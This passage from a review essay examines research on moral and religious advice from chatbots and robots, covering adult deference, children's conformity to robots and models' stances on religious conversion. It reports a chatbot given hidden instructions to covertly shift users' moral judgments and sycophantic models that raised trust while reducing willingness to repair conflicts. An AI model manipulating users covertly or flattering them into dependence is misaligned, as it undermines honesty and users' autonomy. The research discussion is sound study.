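Trust also depends on how an adviser reasons. Utilitarians judge an act by how much good it does overall, so they may approve of killing one person to save five. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted utilitarian advisers, whether AI or human, less than others. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human.

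One possible reason, according to earlier research, is that people who refuse to sacrifice one person for five seem more predictable and more committed to those around them. A chatbot that spoke of promises and duties, as many pastors do, might therefore avoid the distrust people feel toward utilitarians, but people would still distrust it because it is a machine.

### Changing a judgment

People can change their minds after hearing advice from a source they distrust. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an early experiment, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They asked the chatbot several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it.

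The researchers then showed one of these answers to Americans who were considering either the footbridge version of the trolley problem or a version in which a person can save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one. Participants who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read an argument against it. In the footbridge version, the advice reversed the majority's judgment.

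Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought it came from an unnamed "moral advisor". This made almost no difference, though the ChatGPT label may have weakened the advice in the footbridge case (p = 0.054). There was no sign of this in the switch case.

Participants also underestimated the effect on themselves. When asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80 percent said yes, but only 67 percent thought other participants would have. The judgments they said they would have made without advice still leaned towards the advice they had read.

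Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice, as they had planned. People who paid little attention were probably harder to influence, so the effect across all participants may have been smaller. The 2022 version of ChatGPT has since been replaced, but the finding about its readers remains relevant because its inconsistent advice still changed their judgments.

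*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, although it did not sway every decision, particularly those based on negative emotions. Both sources had more influence on people with a stronger fear of being wrong. Trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced people. If that holds for religious advice, surveys of trust would poorly predict who will follow a chatbot's advice.

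*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas rather than trolley problems, which few people ever face. In one of them, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read either selfish or altruistic advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or Frederick Shields, who supposedly had a PhD in philosophy.

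The two kinds of advice produced judgments about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale, whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or a chatbot. Participants still rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than the chatbot's (57.6 points versus 51.1).

In the second study, 490 people first tried a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to give either helpful or useless advice. When one person asked about teammates who did not do their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then received sensible-sounding advice on a moral dilemma. People who had first seen useless advice changed their judgments about as much as people who had seen helpful advice. The useless-advice group's average rating of the system also rose from −33 to about 0 on a scale from −50 to 50.

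The third study compared recommendations given with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to AI separately for each answer, accepting any that seems good enough.

This is some of the best evidence of deference to AI, because a bare recommendation contains no argument that could persuade anyone. But a recommendation can remind people of reasons they already know. A seller who reads only "keep your promise to your uncle" may think again about what a promise means, and adding a paragraph on trust and integrity might make little difference. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking participants to justify their new judgments and apply them to a similar case, much as Hills's account of moral understanding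 requires.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The chatbots in these studies gave one piece of advice on each dilemma. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a conversation in which the chatbot secretly tried to change people's minds.

Researchers recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

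In the moral conversations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It had to use questions and comparisons and never reveal its aim. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again about two weeks later.

| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
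|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless subject | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The researchers express the size of these changes as Cohen's *d*, which divides a change by a measure of how much the ratings vary. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. For strictness, *d* was 1.58 right after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later, although the paper's abstract gives 2.07 for the second figure. For leniency, *d* was 0.83 right after and 1.05 two weeks later.

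The ratings don't show that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, although Teng and colleagues say it did. Right after the conversation, the lenient ratings had fallen by 0.50 and the control ratings by 0.03, a difference of 0.47. Two weeks later they had fallen by 0.67 and 0.20, again a difference of 0.47. For strictness, the common method of dividing each change by the average spread of the two sets of ratings gives a *d* of about 0.95 both times. The researchers' own tests also found no significant change between the second and third ratings.

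It is less certain whether the whole effect lasted. The chatbot nearly always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice, because some were extreme by chance. To check for this drift, the researchers separated the control ratings that began above 5 from those that began below it. Neither set changed significantly during the five minutes, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect.

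Over the next two weeks, however, the higher control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered held steady. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups of ratings narrowed. The lasting effect on leniency is therefore probably smaller than 0.47. Comparing the first and last ratings within these matched sets would give a better estimate.

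Only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness, so a few who changed their minds a lot could account for much of it. Small studies that detect an effect also tend to overestimate its size. The participants averaged 23 years old, and older people with more settled views may be harder to influence.

Chatting about pets is a weak comparison as well, because five minutes of balanced discussion about the manager might also have made people less severe. A third chatbot with no preferred direction could have tested this. Participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that they did not notice the manipulation, but it would have been better to ask them. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, and the study did not measure behaviour.

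Even so, the immediate effect matters for religious chatbots, because their makers write instructions that users normally cannot see. A guru chatbot could lead a user to judge her family more harshly while seeming only to ask thoughtful questions.

### Acting on the advice

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered about 420 people in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked them to decide in advance how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with one of roughly 150 other participants who served as advisers, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those who had an adviser whether it was a human or an AI.

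People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers, with averages of 5.64 and 4.35 on a seven-point scale, and as more rational and convincing. But people donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The advice may still have had an effect. The published figures imply that, compared with getting no advice, talking to the AI could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by as much as £1. A large increase in generosity is unlikely, but a modest decrease is possible.

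The AI's answers help explain the result, since an adviser that mostly approves of people's plans can earn excellent ratings without changing what they do. The AI affirmed what the person planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

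The human advisers were also a weak comparison. They were strangers who wrote about 65 words each, while the AI wrote 525. Only 64 percent of the people they advised believed their adviser was human. A preference for ChatGPT over a terse stranger is weak evidence that someone would prefer it to a priest who has known her for years.

Advice can change behaviour when it clearly favours one course of action. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a human or an AI had written it. They also cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after receiving it than after AI advice. The source of advice can therefore affect behaviour in some settings, though it made no clear difference to the donations.

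The evidence on decisions in people's own lives is self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice, but that doing so does not improve their well-being. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in the study talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships.

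Someone who says he followed advice to be more patient with his brother may have changed very little, and some people would have done the same without the advice. Still, these participants were discussing their own problems, which may give advice more influence than a lottery does. The lack of benefit to well-being is also relevant to whether such deference is undue, because people have less reason to keep following an adviser that doesn't make their lives better, although moral advice can be right without making anyone happier.

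### Flattery and the wish to return

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested how discussing a conflict with an AI that takes their side affects people. They report that talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair the conflict than talking to one that did not flatter them. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

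The sycophantic model's answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to address that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrowed users' attention to their own side. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister missed their mother's birthday. A flattering answer dwells on how hurt she must feel and doesn't mention that her sister might have been ill or ashamed. The woman may then decide not to phone her sister, even though the chatbot never told her not to.

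Participants said they would be less likely to make amends and more likely to return to the AI, but these were stated intentions, and researchers would need to follow participants for months to establish lasting dependence. The finding is worrying mainly because companies have a commercial reason to build advisers that users like and come back to, and in this study those advisers left people less willing to make peace.

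People do not always choose an adviser that agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a values questionnaire and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. In one dilemma, the user must choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, one adviser recommended the party out of care for the friend. Another recommended it because attending would help the user's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

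Participants chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40 percent of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31 percent of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29 percent of the time.

The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. A kind but overworked participant might have wanted to stay at home, in which case the third adviser was telling her what she wanted to hear. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, while Cheng and colleagues asked about conflicts between people. People may find it easier to welcome a challenge when their own conduct is not in question.

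Park and colleagues also asked participants which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12 percent of cases when the AI would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message and 38 percent when it would act for them. People evidently treat consulting an AI differently from letting it decide for them. Participants with the strongest preferences among their values were the most likely to refuse to consult an AI or let it draft a message.

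### Influence without authority

In several of these experiments, advice influenced people in ways that do not seem to depend on moral authority, the weight that an adviser's word adds to the reasons given.

Fluency is one way this can happen. A long, orderly answer may seem wise because it is well written, and this probably accounts for part of AI's high ratings. Fluency explains changed judgments less well, since Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation without reasons changed people's judgments about as much as one with good reasons.

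A chatbot's agreement can also affect what people do without changing their minds. A man who already blames his brother may become more confident after a chatbot takes his side, and then refuse to apologize. His ratings of who was at fault might barely change from before the conversation to after it, even though the conversation affected what he did next.

In religious and family matters, people may follow a chatbot's advice mainly because they want permission. Someone who wants to skip a funeral doesn't need to think the chatbot is wise; he may only want to be able to say that he asked and it told him staying away was fine. Psychologists call it "moral wiggle room" when people exploit uncertainty to act in their own interest while still feeling decent. A chatbot can supply such excuses quickly, and a user who dislikes the first answer can ask again.

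The second study by Landes and colleagues gives this idea some support. Judgments changed by an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 after altruistic advice. In their first study, people had rated selfish advice much worse than altruistic advice, at 39 versus 79 out of 100. People may thus accept permission to be selfish from an adviser they don't admire. Another possible explanation is that most participants began near the altruistic end of the scale, which left more room to move in the selfish direction.

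The finding that labels make little difference has two possible explanations. A philosopher and a chatbot may have equal influence because neither has any authority and people respond only to the advice itself, or because people grant the chatbot as much authority as the philosopher. The label experiments of Krügel and of Landes cannot distinguish these explanations because they did not include the same advice with no source. The AdviceAI study favours the first, because a source that had just produced nonsense should have lost whatever authority it had.

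Henrich's theory can accommodate both these results and those of the experiments on robot preachers, though they may seem to conflict. Participants knew only the philosopher's name and degree, so unlike a monk at Kōdaiji, he had shown no commitment. The theory also predicts little difference between humans and machines on practical matters, which include the laptop dilemma but not the trolley problem.

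### What a direct test would look like

Most of the chatbots in these experiments appeared as ordinary AI assistants, and none had a clerical role. The pastors and the rabbi in Meincke's panel only rated advice. A direct test of whether people defer to AI in a clerical role would need believers making a real decision and a source with religious standing.

Suppose a church asked its members to decide how much of a £50 payment to give to its hardship fund. A chatbot would write advice on the decision, and the pastor would read it and agree to adopt it as his own. Members could then receive the same advice from the pastor, from the chatbot with the church's endorsement, from the chatbot without it, or from an unsigned leaflet. The leaflet would show how much the advice affects giving when no source is named. Because the pastor really had adopted the advice, the researchers would not need to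 deceive anyone about his support for it.

Participants would first say how much they intended to give. The advice would then recommend either more or less, because advice that matched their plan would not show whether they would follow it. Only some of the advice would include reasons. The researchers would record what participants thought of the advice, what they considered right and how much they gave, then offer them a similar decision some months later. A second version of the experiment could let participants talk with the pastor or the chatbot, which would be more realistic but harder to control.

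The number of participants needed would depend on the size of the effect. If, as in the earlier invented example, 60 percent of people followed the priest's advice, 45 percent the chatbot's and 40 percent the leaflet's, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to distinguish the priest from the chatbot. They would need about 1,530 in each group to distinguish the chatbot from the leaflet, far more than most single congregations could supply. These figures assume the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level.

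## Machines as moral teachers of children and students

The adults in those experiments already had views about promises, lies and fairness, but children are still forming theirs. They learn them largely from people whose claims they cannot yet check, including teachers. A machine that takes over part of a teacher's work may therefore affect what pupils value as well as what they know.

### The teacher as society's priest

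The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, a contemporary of Weber, gave the classic account of the teacher's moral authority. His *Education and Sociology* (1922) defined education as the influence of adults on those not yet ready for social life. In his view, a child is born with only an individual self, and education adds a social one made up of shared beliefs, habits and traditions.

In *Éducation et sociologie*, Durkheim compares the teacher to a priest. A priest speaks with authority because he believes in his mission and feels close to the god he speaks for. In the same way, a schoolteacher interprets the great moral ideas of his time and country. Durkheim argues that the teacher's authority comes from his faith in the importance of his work, not from the power to punish. Fear is different from respect, he says, and a punishment has moral value only if the pupil accepts it as just.

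Durkheim compared the pupil to a person under hypnosis, who has few ideas of her own to set against the hypnotist's. He thought children can learn what duty is only from how their parents and teachers speak and behave. Much of this influence is unintended. A teacher who praises patience and then snaps at a slow reader teaches the class something about patience that she didn't mean to teach.

A language model fits this account badly. It has no faith in its task, and being patient with a slow reader takes it no effort. Durkheim also thought that a child cannot trust someone who wavers and goes back on decisions, and chatbots often change their advice when a user objects. It is also unclear whose moral ideas an AI tutor interprets. Durkheim wanted the state to oversee what every school taught, and he thought teachers failed in their duty if they used their authority to spread personal opinions.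 A company that trains an AI tutor makes many choices about values that no education ministry has reviewed.

In Weber's terms, a school that assigns an AI tutor lends it some of the authority of the teacher's office. When a family chooses a tutor for use at home, its authority rests only on its apparent competence and whatever support the parents give it, so the same software could have more authority at school than at home.

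Durkheim wanted pupils to outgrow deference eventually. He wrote that "liberty is the daughter of authority," reasoning that a child who learns to recognise duty in a teacher's words can later find it in her own conscience. In his lectures on moral education, published in 1925, he listed autonomy, the free acceptance and understanding of moral rules, as the third element of morality, after discipline and attachment to a group. By that standard, an AI tutor that settled every moral question for a pupil until she turned 18 would have failed her, even if all its answers were right.

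He probably exaggerated how passive children are. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, children from about the age of four prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before. But while a four-year-old can notice that an adult has called a ball a shoe, she has no similar way to tell that an adult or a machine is wrong about when a promise may be broken.

### Three robots and an eye test

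The best-known experiment on children's conformity to robots, *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), repeated a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after actors posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but his participants went along with the group in 32 percent of such trials. The 2018 study replaced the actors with three Nao robots, humanoids 58 centimetres tall. The robots had individual voices and eye colours, and the experimenter called them Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with them as though they were participants too.

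Sixty adults took the test either alone, with three humans or with three robots. They were much less accurate when the humans gave wrong answers, but the robots had no detectable effect. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in Plymouth, England, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots did worse than those alone on the 12 trials in which the robots were wrong, but no worse on the six in which they were right, so the robots were not merely distracting them. On the 12 trials, 74 percent of these children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer.

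The 74 percent is a share of the children's wrong answers, not of the children. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* reports that children scored 75 percent with the robots present, so they were wrong about 25 percent of the time and gave the robots' wrong answer about 18 percent of the time (74 percent of 25). Some of that agreement was probably chance. If ordinary errors fall equally on the two wrong lines, the 26 percent of errors that did not match the robots' answer would be balanced by another 26 percent that matched it by accident. Conformity would then explain the remaining 48 percent of errors, or about one answer in eight.

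According to Bower, Vollmer suggested to Science News that this may happen because children see a robot as "a social character" and not as a machine. Vollmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the children may have been responding to the authority of the adult who introduced the robots. The setting could have strengthened this effect, since the children were at school and the experimenter had called the task an eye test. If so, the experiment shows how easily a machine can take on the authority of the institution where it is used.

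The study did not test children with human actors, because it is hard to train children to play the part convincingly. The Next Web (2018) objected that without this comparison we cannot tell whether children follow robots more or less than they follow other groups. It also quoted a critic, Cassell, who was not surprised that the robots influenced children, since people had once worried about a Barbie doll that said maths was hard. Both objections are fair, but neither explains why the children and the adults responded differently. Adults may have resisted because knee-high robots did not seem like their peers, and a larger robot might influence them more.

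A line also has a measurable length, which the children could see, so they may have known the right answer and said the wrong one to fit in. Asch's participants conformed less when they wrote their answers privately, and a private answer sheet would have shown whether the children believed the robots.

### A doll that approved of teasing

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) asked 40 children aged four to ten whether five acts were "OK or not OK". Two of the acts were moral wrongs (teasing and hitting another child), and three broke a convention, such as standing up during story time. Some children then played noughts and crosses with either an adult or My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that a researcher secretly controlled. After hearing their partner call every act OK, they answered the questions again. A control group answered twice with no partner.

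Children who heard the adult changed more answers than the control group, mainly about conventions. Children who heard the doll also changed more answers than the control group, but the difference was clear only for moral questions. The researchers found this surprising because children usually hold firmer views on moral questions, such as hitting, than on conventions, such as story time.

The finding is fragile. Only 12 children heard the doll, and at least half of them changed neither moral answer. The doll's two significant results (p = 0.033 and 0.048) were among six comparisons with the control group and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The study also does not show that the doll influenced children's moral answers more than the adult did, because the researchers compared each only with the control group.

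Even the children who changed their answers may not have been persuaded. One child stared at the doll after it approved of teasing, answered "not OK", then answered "OK" to the next three questions. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children were testing what the doll would do.

The second part of the experiment tested obedience. A researcher gave 31 of the children a box, told them not to look inside and left for up to five minutes. Some children were alone, and the adult or the doll encouraged the others once a minute to open the box. Eight children opened it, including six of the 12 with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, five seconds longer than children who were alone. One boy told the doll it was being "very naughty" and moved the box out of its reach.

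He treated the doll as a younger child who did not know the rules, understandably, since Cayla looks and sounds like a toddler. An AI tutor, by contrast, speaks fluently and knows more than the pupil about most subjects. The researchers expect a machine that looks or sounds like an adult to have more influence. Support from adults would also matter. When Cayla contradicted an adult's instruction, the adult's instruction prevailed, but a classroom tutor usually has the teacher's support.

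Another child never agreed with the doll and often scolded it, but said afterwards that it always told the truth. Across the group, children's ratings of the doll's truthfulness and intelligence were unrelated to whether they followed it. As with adults, asking children whether they trust a machine is a poor way to predict what they will do.

### When a robot and a human disagree

There is more research on whom children believe about facts. Usually a human and a robot name familiar objects, and one of them makes mistakes. Each then gives a different name to an object the child has never seen.

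Accuracy usually matters more to children than whether the speaker is human. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed videos of a human and a robot to 111 children aged three to six, who preferred the speaker that had been right before. When both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. They were also more forgiving of the robot, since they tended to think that only the human made mistakes on purpose. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* cautions that the robot's novelty may have attracted them and that a live robot might have a different effect.

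Children's preference for learning from a robot or a human varies with age. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) describes a study in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot over an incompetent human, while three-year-olds had no preference. It made no difference whether the robot looked like a person or a truck. *Robots versus humans*, from Asia Research News, reports that researchers in Singapore found younger preschoolers were more likely to accept new information from the human when the human and the robot had both been inaccurate. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) reports no substantial difference in trust when children played in person with a human or a robot.

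These results conflict less than they seem to. A three-year-old may rely on a human because people are familiar, whereas a five-year-old pays more attention to who gets things right. That attention helps when a machine's errors are obvious. But an AI tutor that is right about fractions every day will pass a five-year-old's test of accuracy, and the pupil may then trust it on other subjects, where its record with fractions is no evidence of accuracy.

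Older children seem to limit that trust according to what they think a machine can do. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, ran three studies with 287 children aged six to nine. The children saw pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour and heard that one could think and remember, another could feel love and tell nice from mean, and a third could feel hunger and pain. In the last study, children trusted the thinking robot over the one that could feel love on factual matters but not on social ones, and trusted it over the one that could feel hunger on both.

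By this logic, being good at maths should not automatically make a tutor a guide to friendship. But the researchers told the children exactly what each robot could do and, in two of the studies, what it could not. A commercial tutor that tells a pupil it is proud of her gives her reason to think it has both kinds of mind.

### Telling people not to cheat

Robots have had little success giving direct moral advice. In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues showed American adults videos of a Nao robot, then had them roll a virtual die in private and report the first number. Reporting a five earned them 90 cents, and reporting a six earned nothing. Before the roll, the robot gave some of them one line of moral advice based on duty, virtue or Confucian role ethics, which stresses what people owe others because of their place in a community.

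| Basis of the advice | What the robot told participants | Reported a five |
|---|---|---|
| None | No further advice | 18 of 51 (35%) |
| Duty | Cheating for a bonus is morally wrong | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Virtue | Cheating for a bonus "will make you a cheater" | 23 of 48 (48%) |
| Confucian role | A good member of their online workers' community would not cheat at others' expense | 20 of 47 (43%) |

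With a fair die, about 17 percent should have rolled a five. Across all four groups, 41 percent reported one, so roughly three in ten of those who rolled something else must have lied to get the top bonus. None of the three kinds of advice produced a statistically significant change. The researchers suggest that participants did not accept the robot as an authority.

The experiment was too small to show that the advice was useless. Even if one line of advice had stopped every false report of a five, the chance of detecting the improvement with groups of about 50 would have been only about 60 percent. The group without advice had also heard the robot explain that cheating would leave less money for the next participant, which is already a moral reason to be honest.

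Larger samples produced the same result. Across three studies with 1,693 people, Kim, Wen and colleagues found no sign that a robot's moral advice reduced cheating, even when they introduced the robot as capable of moral judgment. People who thought the robot had more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be limiting one's freedom. In the Singapore temple, visitors who thought robots had more of a mind found the robot preacher more credible. Seeming to have a mind may therefore make a machine more believable but also make people more inclined to resist its moral advice.

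A robot's rebukes may work differently from its advice. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a robot's rebuke of a dubious command changed people's view of moral standards. They also cite one in which the mere presence of a robot head made people more honest. A machine can evidently affect conduct even when no one takes its advice.

Teaching also involves more than one line of advice. Wen, Kim and colleagues compared a robot's appeals to norms with its appeals to people's roles, and found that reflection exercises may make the appeals to roles more effective. Their results also suggest that people benefit from practising after they hear the robot's moral language. A good teacher does something similar after a playground fight when she asks each child to describe what happened and then has them play together again.

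Older students may resist for another reason. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who agreed with its advice gave their own reasons. If students also question a machine's advice and give their own reasons, it could be useful in an ethics class because they do not defer to it.

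### Learning a subject and learning values

A pupil can learn a lot from a machine without adopting its values. Suppose an AI tutor raises a class's average maths score from 60 to 70. That gain wouldn't show how the tutor had affected the pupils' character or their respect for their teacher. They might have become more honest about what they don't understand because the tutor never laughs at them, or less willing to help each other because help is always available on a screen. They might respect their teacher more because she now has time to talk to them, or less because the tutor explains fractions better.

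Children do not always use "trustworthy" to mean accurate. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) studied middle and high school students who built their own chatbots. Some called a chatbot trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do, even though they had designed it to give wrong answers. Middle school students trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the design warranted. High school students' trust was more conditional and followed quality more closely, though the researchers call this evidence exploratory. If a school asked pupils whether they trusted their tutor, a high score could mean only that the tutor worked as expected.

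The difference between knowledge and values is central to religious education. A girl preparing for confirmation could use the Protestant Catechism-Bot to learn what Luther wrote about bearing false witness, and a test could show that she had learned it. Her church also wants her to stop spreading rumours about a classmate and to keep coming to services after she is confirmed. The research on costly displays suggests that whether she keeps coming depends partly on the example adults set, and a chatbot cannot set that example.

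A chatbot could still help with religious education if adults continued to set the moral example. A volunteer who is unsure of the Westminster catechism might use a chatbot to prepare, then spend the lesson discussing rumours with the students. If the chatbot replaced the volunteer, a student might know more doctrine but have one fewer adult to imitate. She might also treat the chatbot's interpretations as the church's teaching, because the church assigned the chatbot.

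### Are children at greater risk than adults?

Vollmer's experiment is the main evidence that machines influence children more easily than adults. Children's beliefs about robots are consistent with this. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom studied 415 children and 156 adults and found that children generally thought robots had mental lives and moral standing, meaning that it matters morally how people treat them. Older children were more likely to deny that robots have feelings. These findings don't show that children see robots as moral authorities, because a child can think it wrong to mistreat a robot without looking to it for moral advice.

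Other evidence indicates that trust in machines does not simply decline with age. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner that began well and then made a series of mistakes. The older children were less trusting than both the younger children and the adults, and became even more sceptical after the mistakes. Adults have also changed their moral judgments on a system's advice even though it had just recommended potted plants as a way to deal with lazy teammates.

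So age alone does not reliably predict who will follow a machine. The kind of influence also matters. A group of robots swayed children on an easy question, but a single doll could not get children to disobey an adult. None of these experiments compared children and adults by giving both the same moral advice from the same modern chatbot.

Even if children are no more suggestible than adults, the same degree of deference to a machine could do them more harm. An adult can close a chatbot he dislikes, but a pupil usually can't refuse an AI tutor that her school has assigned. She also has fewer independent sources to check its advice against, and she could get into the habit of asking it before she has learned to judge for herself.

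### What a school year could show

Experiments lasting a few minutes are good at isolating a cause. Because the children in Plymouth were randomly assigned, the robots, or the adult's way of presenting them, probably changed what the children said. But neither Vollmer nor Williams tested whether the effect lasted until the next day, and neither compared a machine with a teacher the children knew. Durkheim thought that education works slowly, through patient repetition, and that sudden bursts of it have little effect. If he was right, brief experiments could miss most of a tutor's influence. They could also exaggerate it, because a robot is exciting at first and children may lose interest in it within months.

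In 2018 Vollmer and colleagues wrote that little was known about the long-term effect of social robots on children's development. Much of the newer research is still short-term. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (2026), a study of how Chinese five- and six-year-olds judge humans and robots, used still pictures and did not measure the children's experience with robots. It calls for studies that follow children over time.

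Such a study could randomly assign whole classes to an AI tutor, to the same tutor with a teacher who discusses its answers, or to ordinary lessons. It would need many classes, because pupils who share a teacher tend to be alike. If 10 percent of the variation in pupils' moral judgments came from differences between classes, 1,000 pupils in 40 classes of 25 would provide about as much information as 294 unrelated pupils. Besides testing what pupils had learned, researchers could ask them to judge new dilemmas without the tutor and explain their answers. They could also record whom pupils went to when a friend was in trouble, and check for changes a year after pupils stopped using the tutor.

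## Tests of what models say about faith, and whether values converge

Pupils at a school that uses the same AI tutor in every class all get advice from the same source, and believers who consult a few popular assistants are in a similar position. Showing that this narrows a population's values would require evidence that models give similar answers, that users' views move towards those answers, and that views across the population become less varied as a result. Researchers have tested models' answers much more thoroughly than the effects of those answers on people.

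### Twenty models and 182 conversions

In May 2026 researchers at Brigham Young University published *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, a test of how models respond to people who are thinking of changing religion. In each question, an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion for life felt drawn to another and asked what the model thought. The questions covered every switch between 14 religions, counting atheism and agnosticism, in both directions, which made 182 questions. Twenty models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, each answered every question, giving 3,640 answers.

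GPT 5.4 then scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). To check the scoring, six people rated 28 of the answers. Their consensus ratings agreed closely with GPT 5.4's scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), and 88 percent of the comparisons were within one point.

For each religion *r*, the researchers averaged the scores for joining it (*J*) and for leaving it (*L*). They summarized each model with two measures, where *R* is the number of religions and 8 is twice the neutral score of 4:

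Supportiveness = (1/*R*) × the sum over all religions of (*J* + *L* − 8)

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) × the sum over all religions of |*J* − *L*|

For example, Grok 4.20's answer to a Catholic drawn to Buddhism scored 2. It warned against "spiritual tourism" and noted that Catholics can meditate too. Its answer to a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism scored 7 and suggested that the attraction "may be what Christians call grace". If these were the only two religions, Catholicism would have *J* = 7 and *L* = 2, and Buddhism the reverse. Supportiveness would be 1 for both religions (7 + 2 − 8), and asymmetry would be 5. A model that scored 6 in both directions would have a supportiveness of 4 and an asymmetry of 0. In the study, each *J* and *L* is an average over 13 conversions, so the results are less extreme.

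All 20 models encouraged joining Catholicism more than leaving it, and all 20 did the opposite for Jehovah's Witnesses. On average the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh religions and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. For nine of the 14 religions, too few models agreed for the researchers to report a common preference. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of any kind, while the others tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20 was by far the most asymmetric.

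The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in scores went with each factor.

| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Religion the user would join | 17.9% |
| Religion the user would leave | 12.3% |
| Which model answered | 14.8% |
| Interaction between model and religion | 21.1% |
| Everything else | 34.0% |

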